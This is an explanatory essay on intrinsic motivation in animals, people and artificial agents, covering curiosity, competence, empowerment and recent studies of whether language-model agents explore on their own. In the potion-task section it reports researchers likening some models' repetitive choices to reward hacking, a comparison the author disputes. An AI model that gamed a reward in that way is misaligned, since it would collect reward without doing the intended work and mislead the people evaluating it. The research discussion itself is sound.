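Animals explored even when they were well fed. As Gruaz and colleagues recount, Montgomery reported in 1954 that rats preferred exploring complex mazes to simple ones. Harry Harlow's monkeys repeatedly took mechanical puzzles apart without getting any food for it. Robert Butler's monkeys, kept in a closed box, learned to open a window when the only reward was a view of the room.

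Some of Hull's followers extended his theory with a drive to explore, but exploring doesn't correct a bodily deficit the way eating corrects the lack of food that causes hunger. In 1959, Robert White argued that exploration and play come from a different kind of motive, which he called effectance. In his view, animals and people find it satisfying to have an effect on their surroundings.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes classic experiments with babies that fit White's idea. Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, and three-month-olds learned to kick to make it move. In similar experiments, babies kept activating a mobile or a pattern of lights while hardly looking at it, apart from a quick glance to check that their movement had worked. They smiled and cooed when their own movements controlled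 the mobile, but not when it moved independently of them.

Other psychologists asked what makes somebody curious about a particular thing. Daniel Berlyne attributed it to conflict, which occurs when an observation suggests incompatible responses and the observer lacks the information to choose between them. An animal with a duck's bill and a beaver's tail might have this effect. George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes later work suggesting that people must also expect to learn something by looking further.

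Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, from the 1980s, includes three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (connection to other people). Only competence closely resembles any of the artificial motives described so far.

### An artificial agent with deficits

Hull's theory has an artificial counterpart too. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed, an agent has internal levels such as energy or temperature, each with a target. A simple version with one level uses these formulas:

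drive = (target − level)²

reward = drive before the action − drive after it

Suppose the target for energy is 10, the agent's level is 4, and every meal adds 3.

| Meal | Energy before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 to 7 | 36 to 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 to 10 | 9 to 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 to 13 | 0 to 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth less as the agent fills up, and the third one leaves it worse off. The agent can't gain by starving itself and then eating again. If its energy falls from 10 to 4, it loses 36 points. Eating its way back to 10 earns 36 points, but these count for slightly less because they come later.

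This agent has real deficits, at least within its simulation, but its design has the same limitation as Hull's theory. Once every level is at its target, the agent can't do better than keep it there. It may explore to find food for later, but it gets no reward for exploring a complex maze that contains no food. Giving an agent bodily needs therefore makes it more like an animal in one respect without making it curious.

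### Where the resemblance ends

Evolution shaped human motives, and upbringing and culture then directed them towards particular activities, whereas researchers write the formulas for artificial motives. The difference is smaller when researchers select a formula by its results, as Singh and colleagues did when they searched for the reward function that led agents to eat the most. But they chose a single, explicit criterion for their search, and no designer chose one for evolution.

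Human curiosity also competes with bodily states such as hunger, fear and fatigue, and sometimes overrides them. Gruaz and colleagues cite experiments in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick, and monkeys gave up juice for information about future rewards. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards can make similar sacrifices. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird, for example, could get more reward for a neglected action than for a worm. However, most of these agents have no body that the sacrifice could harm.

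Hunger returns a few hours after a meal, whether or not the eater has learned anything. A novelty bonus based on visits does not recover with time, so an agent gets no more bonus for returning to a room after a year than after a day. The bird's reward for neglected actions did recover. Empowerment may never decline, since an agent that has found the most open place on a grid can collect the same reward there forever.

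People usually have several motives at once, and the balance between them shifts during the day. Most artificial agents have one intrinsic reward, or a sum of several with fixed weights. The homeostatic agent is more flexible, because the value of its next meal depends on how hungry it is, but a designer still has to list its needs in advance.

These motives differ most from human drives in leaving out other people. None of the formulas for curiosity, learning progress or empowerment refers to another agent, so none contains a need for company or approval. Other people also affect which events humans learn from. Yiu and colleagues describe an experiment in which two-year-olds saw a hand push a toy car into a block, which turned on a light. The children could then turn on the light themselves. When the car moved on its own, they looked towards the light in expectation but didn't try to turn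 it on. An agent that learns only from its own actions would learn nothing from watching the hand.

Human motives come with feelings. Hunger is unpleasant, and many psychologists think that unsatisfied curiosity is too, although *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* reports that the evidence is disputed. A reward of −1 affects an artificial agent's learning in the same way whether or not the agent feels bad, so the reward alone is not evidence of a feeling.

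### Five properties of specific curiosity

A person reading a detective novel wants to know who the killer is. *Five Properties* calls this specific curiosity, and it depends on a known unknown, something the reader can think about without knowing what it is. The question and its answer also have to come from different situations. If the page that introduced the murder also named the killer, the reader would have nothing to be curious about.

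Most of the intrinsic rewards described earlier lack at least part of this pattern.

| Property | In a reader | In standard intrinsic rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Directedness | Turns the pages to find the killer | Only if the agent can predict where it will learn something |
| Cessation when satisfied | Loses interest in the question once it has an answer | Immediate for information gain when one observation settles the question, gradual for novelty |
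| Voluntary exposure | Buys another detective novel to have new questions | Usually absent, because the reward doesn't distinguish questions from answers |
| Transience | May drop the question after a distraction | Absent |
| Coherent long-term learning | Builds on existing interests and knowledge | Partly present in learning progress, which favours what the agent can learn now |

The paper's main objection to intrinsic rewards is that they are reactive. An agent can collect a novelty bonus only by observing something, and afterwards that observation is no longer new. The agent may therefore learn to return to a place near the unknown instead of entering it. This objection is weaker for agents that plan for expected information gain, such as the robot that left the dark to read a sign, because they identify what they need to find out before they move.

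Experiments with people support the properties to different degrees. When researchers put a trivia question beside a lift and the answer in the stairwell, more people used the stairs, which suggests directedness. In another study, people made less effort to see the solution to a puzzle when it was offered a day later instead of immediately. This is only partial evidence for transience, because the offer reminded them of the question. Few experiments have directly tested whether curiosity ends when people get their answer.

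The paper also presents an agent with the first three properties. It moved on a grid of 121 squares, with a square in the middle representing a bookshop. Whenever the agent entered the bookshop, a separate module made it curious and gave it a target near the top of the grid. The agent then planned the shortest route there, with a penalty of −1 for each step before it arrived. Its curiosity ended when it reached the target.

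The agent learned to go back to the bookshop because of how it updated its value estimates. While it was curious, it gave each square a temporary rating, which was lower for squares further from the target. The lower the rating, the more the agent raised its permanent estimate of that square's value. The bookshop was at the start of every trip, so its permanent estimate rose the most. Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps each, the agent learned to prefer the bookshop to the places where it found its answers.

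The researchers chose this rule by intuition, and they gave the agent a perfect map and the module that determined when it should be curious and where it should look. The agent therefore didn't have to recognise a good question, which is probably the hardest part of curiosity. It also isn't obvious that every machine should have all five properties. Transience helps a person with limited attention move on, but a machine with enough memory might do better to save the question for later.

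### Four meanings of competence

Self-determination theory describes the need for competence in words. In *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025) tried to match it with formulas from reinforcement learning. They started from an earlier analysis of texts published between 1985 and 2023, which had found four meanings of the term.

| Meaning | What the person notices | A matching artificial reward |
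|---|---|---|
| Effectance | An action has had consequences | The change an agent makes in its observations |
| Skill use | There is an occasion for a skill, or the skill is in use | How easily an observer can tell which skill the agent is using |
| Task performance | A task that requires skill is going well | Closeness to a self-chosen goal, or learning progress |
| Capacity growth | Skills are getting better or more numerous | Learning progress |

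Rewards for using a skill and for improving it can lead to different choices. A pianist who plays a piece she has already mastered uses her skill and performs well, but she isn't improving. A reward for skill use would encourage her to keep playing it, while a reward for learning progress would be zero. Self-determination theory treats using a skill and improving it as satisfying a single need, so it doesn't predict which piece she will pick.

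One of the matched systems, CURIOUS, shows what a precise answer looks like. It controls a simulated robot arm and picks a type of goal *i* with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σ|LP|

where N is the number of types, LP is the learning progress on each, and ε is the share of choices made at random. Suppose there are four types and ε is 0.2. The agent's success rate has risen by 0.3 on the first type, fallen by 0.1 on the second and stayed the same on the others. It will practise the first type 65% of the time, the second 25% and the others 5% each. The second type gets attention because the agent is forgetting it.

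Other artificial motives match the psychological theories less closely. A system called RIDE rewards effectance by dividing the size of a change by the square root of the number of visits to the resulting state. A change of size 2 earns 2 points the first time and 0.2 the hundredth time. This fits White's original account, which required novelty, but recent versions of the theory do not require it. For capacity growth, Lintunen and colleagues also consider a system that learns a new skill after each notable event, such as a light turning on. The system gets no reward for having more skills, so its repertoire grows without a motive for growth. Its programmers also decided which events were notable.

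Learning progress fits parts of three of the four meanings of competence. Lintunen and colleagues count this in favour of treating competence as one need, though the descriptions might also be too vague to rule learning progress out. They found other meanings much harder to connect. For instance, it is unclear what noticing an effect has to do with performing well at an intended task.

The formulas by Lintunen and colleagues also revealed conditions that the theory leaves unstated. A person can't enjoy causing an effect without being able to tell it from changes that would have happened anyway, and can't notice using a skill without being able to tell it from other skills. Lintunen and colleagues only compared definitions. They didn't test whether any of the formulas predicts what people do, and they didn't cover autonomy or relatedness.

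### When payment reduces interest

Autonomy is central to the theory's best-known prediction, that paying people for something they enjoy can make them enjoy it less. In 1971, Deci had students solve block puzzles in three sessions and paid half of them for each solution in the second session only. During a break in every session, he secretly measured how long they kept working on the puzzles when they could do something else. The paid students spent less of the break on the puzzles in the third session than in the first, unlike the unpaid students. The experiment was small, and the difference was statistically weak.

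Later experiments found clearer effects. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked to draw. The researchers promised some of them a certificate for drawing, and these children later spent about half as much of their free time drawing as those who received no certificate or an unexpected one.

Psychologists then argued for decades about how general the effect is. In 1994, Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of many experiments and concluded that rewards do little harm overall. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan published a larger analysis in 1999, which found that expected tangible rewards reduced people's interest in enjoyable tasks, but unexpected ones did not. Rewards did no significant harm when the task was boring to begin with. Praise raised the interest of adults but not of children.

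The cause is also in dispute. According to self-determination theory, payment makes people feel that somebody else controls what they do. However, several studies found that people's interest changed even when their view of what caused their behaviour did not. The behaviourist Alyce Dickinson suggested that people may tire of an activity after repeating it.

An agent that adds its rewards together has no built-in tendency to lose interest in an activity after being paid for it. Suppose a robot gets a curiosity reward of 0.5 for working on a puzzle and 0.3 for looking out of the window. A payment of 1 raises the total for the puzzle to 1.5. When the payment ends, the total falls back to 0.5, and the robot should still prefer the puzzle. Payment would undermine its interest only if it lowered the 0.5 itself, and adding the two rewards together doesn't make one depend on the other.

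The robot's interest could still fall indirectly. If payment makes it practise more, it will learn to predict the puzzle better, and its curiosity reward might drop to 0.2. It would then turn to the window as soon as the payment stopped. This looks like undermining but is closer to Dickinson's explanation. Comparing the robot with an unpaid one that has practised just as much would test this. If repetition is the whole cause, both should be equally curious.

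Designers could reproduce the human effect by lowering the weight on curiosity whenever the agent expects an external reward. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* cites evidence that reward and curiosity don't simply add up in people, so an accurate model of human interest would need an adjustment like this. A robot that only has to explore a building would do better without it.

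### Would a perfect planner get bored?

People also get bored with repetition when nobody pays them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued in his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* that an intelligent agent need not. An agent that maximises a goal has a reason to explore while it might still find something better. Once the agent is sure enough that it has found the best option, it has no reason to stop repeating that option. In the earlier example of the two machines, getting bored with the better one would only lower the agent's score.

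Yudkowsky concluded that boredom is a particular human value and won't appear in a machine just because the machine is intelligent. People who want a varied future can't rely on a powerful optimiser to pursue one.

One reply is that real agents can't calculate when exploring is no longer worthwhile, so they need a simple rule, such as leaving an activity once they stop learning from it. We may have evolved boredom for this reason, and Oudeyer and colleagues gave their robot dog a similar rule. A limited agent in a changing world might therefore be easily bored, even if its goal doesn't include variety.

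The reply makes something like boredom more likely in limited agents, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky. An agent that uses boredom only as a means could drop it once it had a better way to decide when to explore. This boredom would also only roughly resemble the human kind. A person may enjoy a favourite song for the hundredth time, while an agent that seeks compression progress would lose interest once it had found the shortest description of the recording. The same agent might keep studying a table of tide measurements that would bore most people.

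### What people seek when they can choose

According to *The Curious U*, researchers first proposed learning progress as a practical way for artificial agents to learn, and only later suggested that the human brain might use something similar.

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose freely among four activities that ranged from easy to impossible to learn. They built computer models of these choices using people's success rate and their learning progress, which is how fast they were improving. People used their success rate to avoid easy activities, but models that also included learning progress described their choices best.

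Poli, Meyer and colleagues, in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a similar pattern with sequences of events that people could partly learn to predict. Participants were more likely to stay with a source of events when they were learning faster from it. When they moved on, expected progress and novelty both influenced which source they chose next.

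Empowerment has support from a much larger group. In 2023, Franziska Brändle and colleagues analysed the choices of 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and can combine them into as many as 720 objects. The players preferred combinations likely to produce objects useful for making many more. This preference disappeared in a version without meaningful names or pictures, so people apparently used their knowledge of the real world to judge which objects would be useful. Empowerment here refers to how many new objects something could lead to, which is a looser notion than channel capacity. In a game about making objects, it is also hard to distinguish from ordinary planning to discover as many as possible.

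*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared people and artificial agents in a simplified version of the survival game Crafter. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over played for up to 20 minutes without a score or a goal. One type of agent was trained to seek information, another to seek varied states, and a third to stay alive and unlock achievements. Each type had 13 training runs of a million steps.

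Adults explored better than both intrinsically motivated agents on every measure. The agent rewarded for achievements unlocked nearly as many per game as the adults did, but agents needed over 100 times as much experience as people to reach similar results. The comparison reflects prior knowledge as well as motives, because 54% of the adults and 77% of the children had already played Minecraft, a similar game.

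People who unlocked more achievements also visited more varied states and had more empowerment. Information gain was not related to achievements, perhaps because a player can collect a lot of information by pressing buttons that do nothing. Variety rose quickly then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be a better guide early on and empowerment a better one later.

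The researchers' measurements can't show which of these the players were seeking. The researchers described each state partly by what the player was carrying, and they added up empowerment over all states. A player who collected more materials would usually reach more distinct states and so score higher on both measures, whatever the reason for collecting them. The children's remarks hint more directly at what they wanted. Among the ten who said enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often, such as getting stones, also tended to unlock more achievements (a correlation of 0.8). Ten children are too few to settle much, but the pattern resembles the behaviour of an autotelic agent, which sets its own goals.

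Yiu and colleagues separated control from variety more cleanly. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that made stars. The first always made a star of the same size. The second had slots of different sizes, and the slot's size determined the star's size. The third made stars of random sizes. Only the second offered variety that people could control, so it gave them the most empowerment.

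46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the correct new slot on the second machine when they had to make an extra-small star, compared with 33% expected by chance. In another experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, each machine controlled either size or brightness, while the other feature varied at random. Most children and most adults picked the machine that controlled the feature they needed.

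These tasks show that people recognise and use control, but the tasks came with a goal, and control was a means to reach it. The researchers tested motive better at the end of the first experiment, when they asked people which machine they would keep for work and which for play.

| Machine | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable and varied | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
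| Controllable only | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

(Some of these shares follow from the reported test statistics. The paper gives 66.7% for adults who chose the random machine for work, which is impossible if 75% chose another, and the statistic corresponds to 6.7%.)

Both groups chose the random machine more often when the choice was about play. Adults still preferred the machine with the most empowerment, but the children's choices were spread almost evenly. Yiu and colleagues see the two experiments as evidence that children use empowerment to learn about causes. The play result gives weaker support to the idea that children want control for its own sake, since play was the situation where they had no other use for it.

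## Whether language-model agents explore from motives of their own

A language model can write that it would rather keep a machine for play, just as a child might say. But this is poor evidence that the model has that preference, because it learned to write from people who had such preferences.

A language model's behavior is nearly as hard to interpret. A language-model agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the model's output as actions, such as terminal commands, and returns the results as text. The model first learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of mostly human writing. Its developers then trained it to behave like a certain character, usually a helpful assistant. Finally, whoever runs the agent writes a prompt that describes its situation and sometimes its personality.

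Suppose such an agent opens a drawer that has nothing to do with its task. There are three possible explanations:

- Imitation: in stories, people who come across a closed drawer usually open it, and the model continues the story.
- Instruction: the prompt asks the agent to look around, or describes it as somebody who would.
- A stable disposition: training has left the model with a general tendency to look into unknown places, and this hardly depends on the prompt or on how the text describes the drawer.

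A model might have acquired a stable disposition from stories, so the explanations differ mainly in what the behaviour depends on now. None of them involves an intrinsic reward at the moment of acting, because most language-model agents receive no reward after training. Any motive of their own must therefore be a disposition from training or a goal that the model forms as it writes out its plans.

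### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put language-model agents in a simulated world without giving them a task. They connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7, to a body on an island. The island had hills of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, as well as 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The agent could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes, but nobody told the agents this.

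Thirteen agents ran separately for 30 hours each. Every hour, the program cleared each agent's context (the text the model can see) and reset the island. Only the agent's files remained, including one for events and one for knowledge and techniques. The model's weights never changed, so anything an agent learned had to be in those files.

The agents climbed hills, built towers and rolled the rock at cubes arranged like bowling pins. One placed the ring on a hill as a basketball hoop. Another made a different figure out of cubes in each of 25 consecutive sessions, after checking its notes for shapes it had already used. When an agent accidentally threw the ring into the sea, it built a heart as a memorial. None of the formulas for curiosity would reward building a memorial, but people often write about memorials, so imitation probably explains at least this episode.

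Other episodes look more like research. Several agents discovered that a cube flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump. One suspected that the cube inherits the thrower's speed, predicted that a throw on the way down would therefore fall short, and confirmed it. The researchers hadn't known the island had this rule, which a coding model had added when it wrote the program.

Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents showed four signs of play: they set their own rules, repeated activities with variations, pretended, and pursued activities for their own sake. A language model scored the transcripts and gave Opus 4.7 about five times as many points as the smaller Haiku 4.5 for each sign. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

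### What the agents learned

The researchers then gave each agent four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared the results with those of 13 new agents whose memory files were empty.

| Task | Agents with 30 hours on the island | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build towers of five cubes | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
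| Throw a cube onto the Spire without climbing | 3 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | About the same | About the same |

The 12 cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent needed the trick with the rock to build more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, it built two towers instead of six, and its other scores stayed the same. When they deleted the mid-jump throw from another agent's files, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a cube onto the Spire.

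Memory could also do harm. One agent had noted that placing cubes was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Another had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never went onto a hill in 30 hours.

These edits are good evidence that the agents acquired knowledge and used it later. They don't show that agents learn better from play than from other kinds of experience, because the new agents had no experience. To test that, the researchers would have needed a third group that spent 30 hours on assigned exercises.

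Cloos and colleagues also argue that the agents can't have merely replayed examples from their training, since the island was new to them. They are right, but this doesn't rule out imitation. A model that continues the story of a curious scientist will carry out real experiments and get real results if its words control a body.

### How much the prompt contributed

The agents had no task, but they did have instructions. Each agent started every session with a file that described it as "naturally curious", easily bored, and fond of exploring and learning, and the researchers instructed it to adopt this personality. Whenever the model stopped, the program sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The file for knowledge opened with advice to separate verified claims from hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis, which is close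 to a guide to running experiments.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more Opus agents without the personality file. They also cut their own addition to the system prompt to little more than the location of the files and the address of the world. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so Opus 4.7 apparently tries many things even without being told that it is curious. But five runs could easily miss a moderate effect, and the comparison covered which activities the agents recorded, not how much they explored. The agents also still had the advice about hypotheses in their memory files and, apparently, the messages telling them to continue.

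Those messages matter because the model often ended its turn as if it were finished. Before the researchers introduced the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Even with the resets, some agents occasionally answered the message with a single full stop and did nothing. An agent with a strong drive to explore shouldn't need this much prodding, though the idling may have come from trouble with very long contexts rather than a lack of interest.

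The personality file also wasn't enough to make every model playful. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the same file and did far less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. Opus 4.7, by contrast, was playful even without the file. This difference is the study's best evidence that the behaviour comes from something in the trained model (or in the coding assistant around it, which also differed). It doesn't show whether that something is a general tendency to explore or a habit of continuing open-ended scenes in a lively way.

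### The potion task

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a smaller world in which they could count every choice. In each trial, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe of two or four ingredients in the right order. The flask fills if the recipe is correct and stays empty otherwise. After 12 practice trials, the player chooses potions freely for 144 trials, then has to make every potion in a surprise test.

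Nobody paid the 175 human participants for learning recipes or told them about the test, so anything they learned beyond what the game required came largely from their own motivation. The researchers compared them with five models, each of which played a text version of the game 50 times. One, Centaur, is a language model further trained on data from psychology experiments.

| Player | Correct in the free trials | Correct in the test | Chose the same potion as before | Entropy of choices |
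|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 2.41 bits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 2.18 bits |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.17 bits |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.29 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.17 bits |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 2.03 bits |

(The entropies are averages, converted to bits. A player who chose all six potions equally often would score 2.58.)

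GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one recipe and made that potion repeatedly. In the test they got about one potion in six right, which is what a player who knows a single recipe would score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse: in all 50 runs, the potion it chose most often was the first on the list, and it kept choosing that potion although it hardly ever succeeded. Centaur switched potions often but didn't learn much. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. Its choices resembled people's on several measures, though its success rates varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person.

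The players had enough time to try every recipe. Four potions had two ingredients and 12 possible recipes each, and two had four ingredients and 24 possible recipes each, so trying them all in order takes at most 4 × 12 + 2 × 24 = 96 trials. An agent that sought learning progress would have stopped making a potion once it knew the recipe, because it would learn nothing by making it again.

Molinaro and colleagues compare the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 to reward hacking, in which a system collects a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The comparison seems too strong, because the prompt introduced "an alchemy game where you create potions" and didn't mention learning, so a model that created the same potion over a hundred times was playing the game as described. The result does suggest that these models had little motive to learn recipes they didn't need, since people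 learned many of them without needing to.

The researchers checked several other explanations. When they let GPT-5 reason before each choice, it succeeded in 99% of the free trials but repeated its previous potion even more often. Asking the models to act like a student in a psychology study changed little. Replacing potions with acrobatic moves raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success from 7% to 45%, but it still repeated its previous goal 96% of the time. The newer GPT-5.4 played the original game in a web browser, as people had, and also kept choosing the same potions whether or not it succeeded.

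### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The agents on the island were inventive, while most of the models in the potion task were stuck. Part of the difference comes from the choice of models. The studies roughly agree on OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.5 did little on the island and GPT-5 was repetitive with potions, but Molinaro and colleagues didn't test Opus 4.7.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both studies. Cloos and colleagues ran 13 agents with this model for ten hours each, and these agents showed all four signs of play, though less strongly than those with Opus 4.7. In the potion study, the same model could hardly get past the first item on a list. This difference is hard to reconcile with a stable disposition to explore, at least in Sonnet 4.5.

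The situations differed in several ways that could explain the change. The agents on the island were told they were curious, and the researchers removed that description only for Opus 4.7, so nobody knows how Sonnet 4.5 would have behaved without it. The potion game also showed whether each attempt had succeeded, which gave a model something to maximise, whereas nothing on the island counted as success. An agent on the island could also invent a basketball game, while the potion player could only answer with a number from 0 to 5.

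What an agent sees of its past actions might also affect whether it explores. Models playing the potion game saw a list of all their earlier choices, and a model trained to continue text may simply continue a list that says "potion 0" forty times. The agents on the island started afresh each hour with a summary of what they had already done, which makes a new activity the natural next entry. However, Molinaro and colleagues found that showing the models only the last 12 trials hardly changed which potions they chose, so a long list can't be the whole explanation.

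The studies also judge models by different standards. Molinaro and colleagues asked whether models choose goals as people do. Cloos and colleagues had no human players for comparison. An agent that spends 25 sessions drawing with cubes might look narrow next to a person on the same island.

### Five requirements for curiosity

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) defines curiosity by how an agent works, not by how lively its behaviour looks. Schmidhuber, who proposed learning progress and compression progress, is a co-author. The paper argues that current language-model agents explore "stochastically", because the model is a fixed function from context to next-word probabilities, and only the context and the way a program samples from the model vary. In its example, an agent studying a new material isn't curious if it generates many hypotheses and tests them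 in an arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis and run the one that should teach it the most.

The older research on curiosity yields five requirements. An agent that meets the first four is curious, and one that also meets the fifth has open-ended curiosity. The last column applies each requirement to the agents on the island.

| Requirement | What the agent has to do | Opus 4.7 on the island |
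|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the world will respond to its actions | In some experiments, but nobody scored the predictions |
| Update from interaction | Predict better because of what it has just observed | Very likely, since it learned techniques that no prompt contained |
| Act to learn | Choose actions because it expects to learn from them | In some episodes |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its context | Yes, in its files |
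| Choose what to investigate | Find its own questions | Yes, within a world that people designed |

Retention has the strongest support. Amayuelas and colleagues propose to test it by clearing an agent's context and measuring how well the agent predicts with and without its stored files. Cloos and colleagues ran nearly the same test by comparing experienced agents with new ones and deleting single techniques, but they measured performance instead of predictions.

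Acting to learn is the hardest requirement to meet. Amayuelas and colleagues don't count a growing store of useful notes as acting to learn, because it changes how an agent acts on what it knows, not what it investigates next. They make this objection to Voyager, an earlier agent that played Minecraft and saved its skills as code. The island agent's test of a throw on the way down was informative, and the agent seems to have chosen it for that reason. But it spent most of its last 15 hours arranging the same few objects in patterns, from which it could learn very little about the island.

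A fixed function can do more than the word "stochastically" suggests. The optimal planner in a Bayes-adaptive decision process is a fixed function that maps everything the agent has observed to its next action, and it explores as well as possible for its goal. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent directed exploration. Whether a particular model has learned such a function is a separate question, on which Amayuelas and colleagues are more careful. When the relevant computation might take place inside the model, they conclude only that nobody has shown that the model is curious.

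### Can a model be curious within its context?

A language model can learn from examples in its context without any change to its weights. For example, it can predict the eleventh toss of a trick coin after reading the first ten. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept that this meets the first two requirements for learning from interaction, but not the other two. Better predictions don't make a model look for informative observations, and what it has learned disappears when the observations leave the context.

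Could the missing part be added? Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trained a separate policy to collect observations and rewarded it according to how much they helped a model that learns only from its context. The reward they propose for an observation *o*ₜ is

r = Σ [log₂ p(later observation | everything before it) − log₂ p(later observation | everything before it except *o*ₜ)]

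where the sum runs over all later observations. The program calculates it by hiding *o*ₜ from the model and checking how much worse the later predictions become.

The trick coin has either two heads or two tails, so a model that sees the first toss can predict all the later ones. If the program hides the first toss, the second carries 1 bit of surprise for the model and the rest carry none. The first toss therefore scores 1 bit, which is exactly the information gain. A toss of a coin that the model knows is fair scores zero, because hiding it makes no later prediction worse.

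The reward fails when actions have lasting effects. Suppose a robot knows that a button opens a door half the time and that the door then stays as it is. It presses the button and sees the door open. This helps it predict the next image, which will also show an open door, so the observation earns 1 bit even though the robot has learned nothing about how the door works. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward calculated from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain on average in every environment.

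If the result of an action depends only on that action and on fixed rules, the problem disappears. The average reward is then never higher than the true information gain, and approaches it as the episodes get longer. The researchers tested this in three such settings: mapping an unknown function, the code-breaking game Mastermind, and a set of rules for how potions transform stones. In the two games without noise, rewarding surprise worked about as well as the new reward. When they added noise, the policy rewarded for surprise did worse than random choices, while the new reward still worked.

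The potion task of Molinaro and colleagues also belongs to this favourable class, because a recipe works or fails regardless of earlier attempts. Learning within the context could therefore support curiosity in this task, but most of the models showed none, probably because nobody had trained them to seek information there. Elmoznino and colleagues had to train a policy for that purpose, which supports the claim that a model can learn to predict from context but needs another source for its motive to explore. Their model was also small and trained for each setting. They warn that large language models are often badly calibrated and that learning within a context levels off as the context grows.

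### Bonuses for unusual answers

Some developers do add a reward called curiosity when they train language models to reason. In this kind of training, the model writes many solutions to a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. The model may settle early on one method and stop trying others. Curiosity-Driven Exploration, a training method from 2025, counters this with a bonus for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model itself found the text it wrote:

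perplexity = 2^(average surprise per token, in bits)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and every answer earns a bonus of a tenth of its perplexity. If the model gave every token of a familiar solution a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gave every token of an unusual solution a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. When both solutions are correct, the familiar one earns 1.11 points and the unusual one 1.20, so training no longer favours the method the model was already most likely to use. The bonus needs a limit, because a page of random words might have a perplexity of 1,000 and would earn 100 points despite being wrong.

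Amayuelas and colleagues object that this bonus is high when a model's output is surprising given its own predictions, whether or not the model has learned anything about the world. They accept that varied answers can help a model escape a poor method, but don't consider this curiosity. They consider WorldLLM much closer to curiosity. It keeps a set of written hypotheses about how a text world works, revises them after each observation, and favors actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. It meets the first four requirements without changing any weights, although people specified the environment its hypotheses are about.

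A perplexity bonus is formally an intrinsic reward because it depends on the model's own predictions, but it exists only during training. Afterwards, the model may tend to vary its answers, though this doesn't necessarily lead it to explore its surroundings, for example by opening a drawer.

### Estimating a language-model agent's control

One can estimate a language-model agent's effective empowerment, the control it actually uses, from records of its behaviour. Suppose a web agent clicks each of eight buttons equally often. Without a password, every button leads to the same error page, so the estimate is zero bits. Once the agent has the password, each button opens a different page and the estimate rises to 3 bits. The main difficulty with text is deciding which observations count as different. If the error page shows the current time, a naive comparison would count every visit as a new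 result.

Such an estimate can't show whether the agent wants control. The agent may have looked for the password only because its task required a page behind the login. To test for a motive, researchers would have to offer the agent passwords that are useless for its task and see whether it collects them anyway.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

On the island, several explanations predicted the same behaviour. A better experiment would put them in conflict.

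| Change to the experiment | If the agent imitates | If it follows instructions | If it has a stable disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every hint that it should explore | Explores where the scene resembles a story | Hardly explores | Explores as before |
| Give the informative object a dull description and a useless one a mysterious description | Prefers the mysterious object | Has no preference unless the prompt suggests one | Prefers the informative object |
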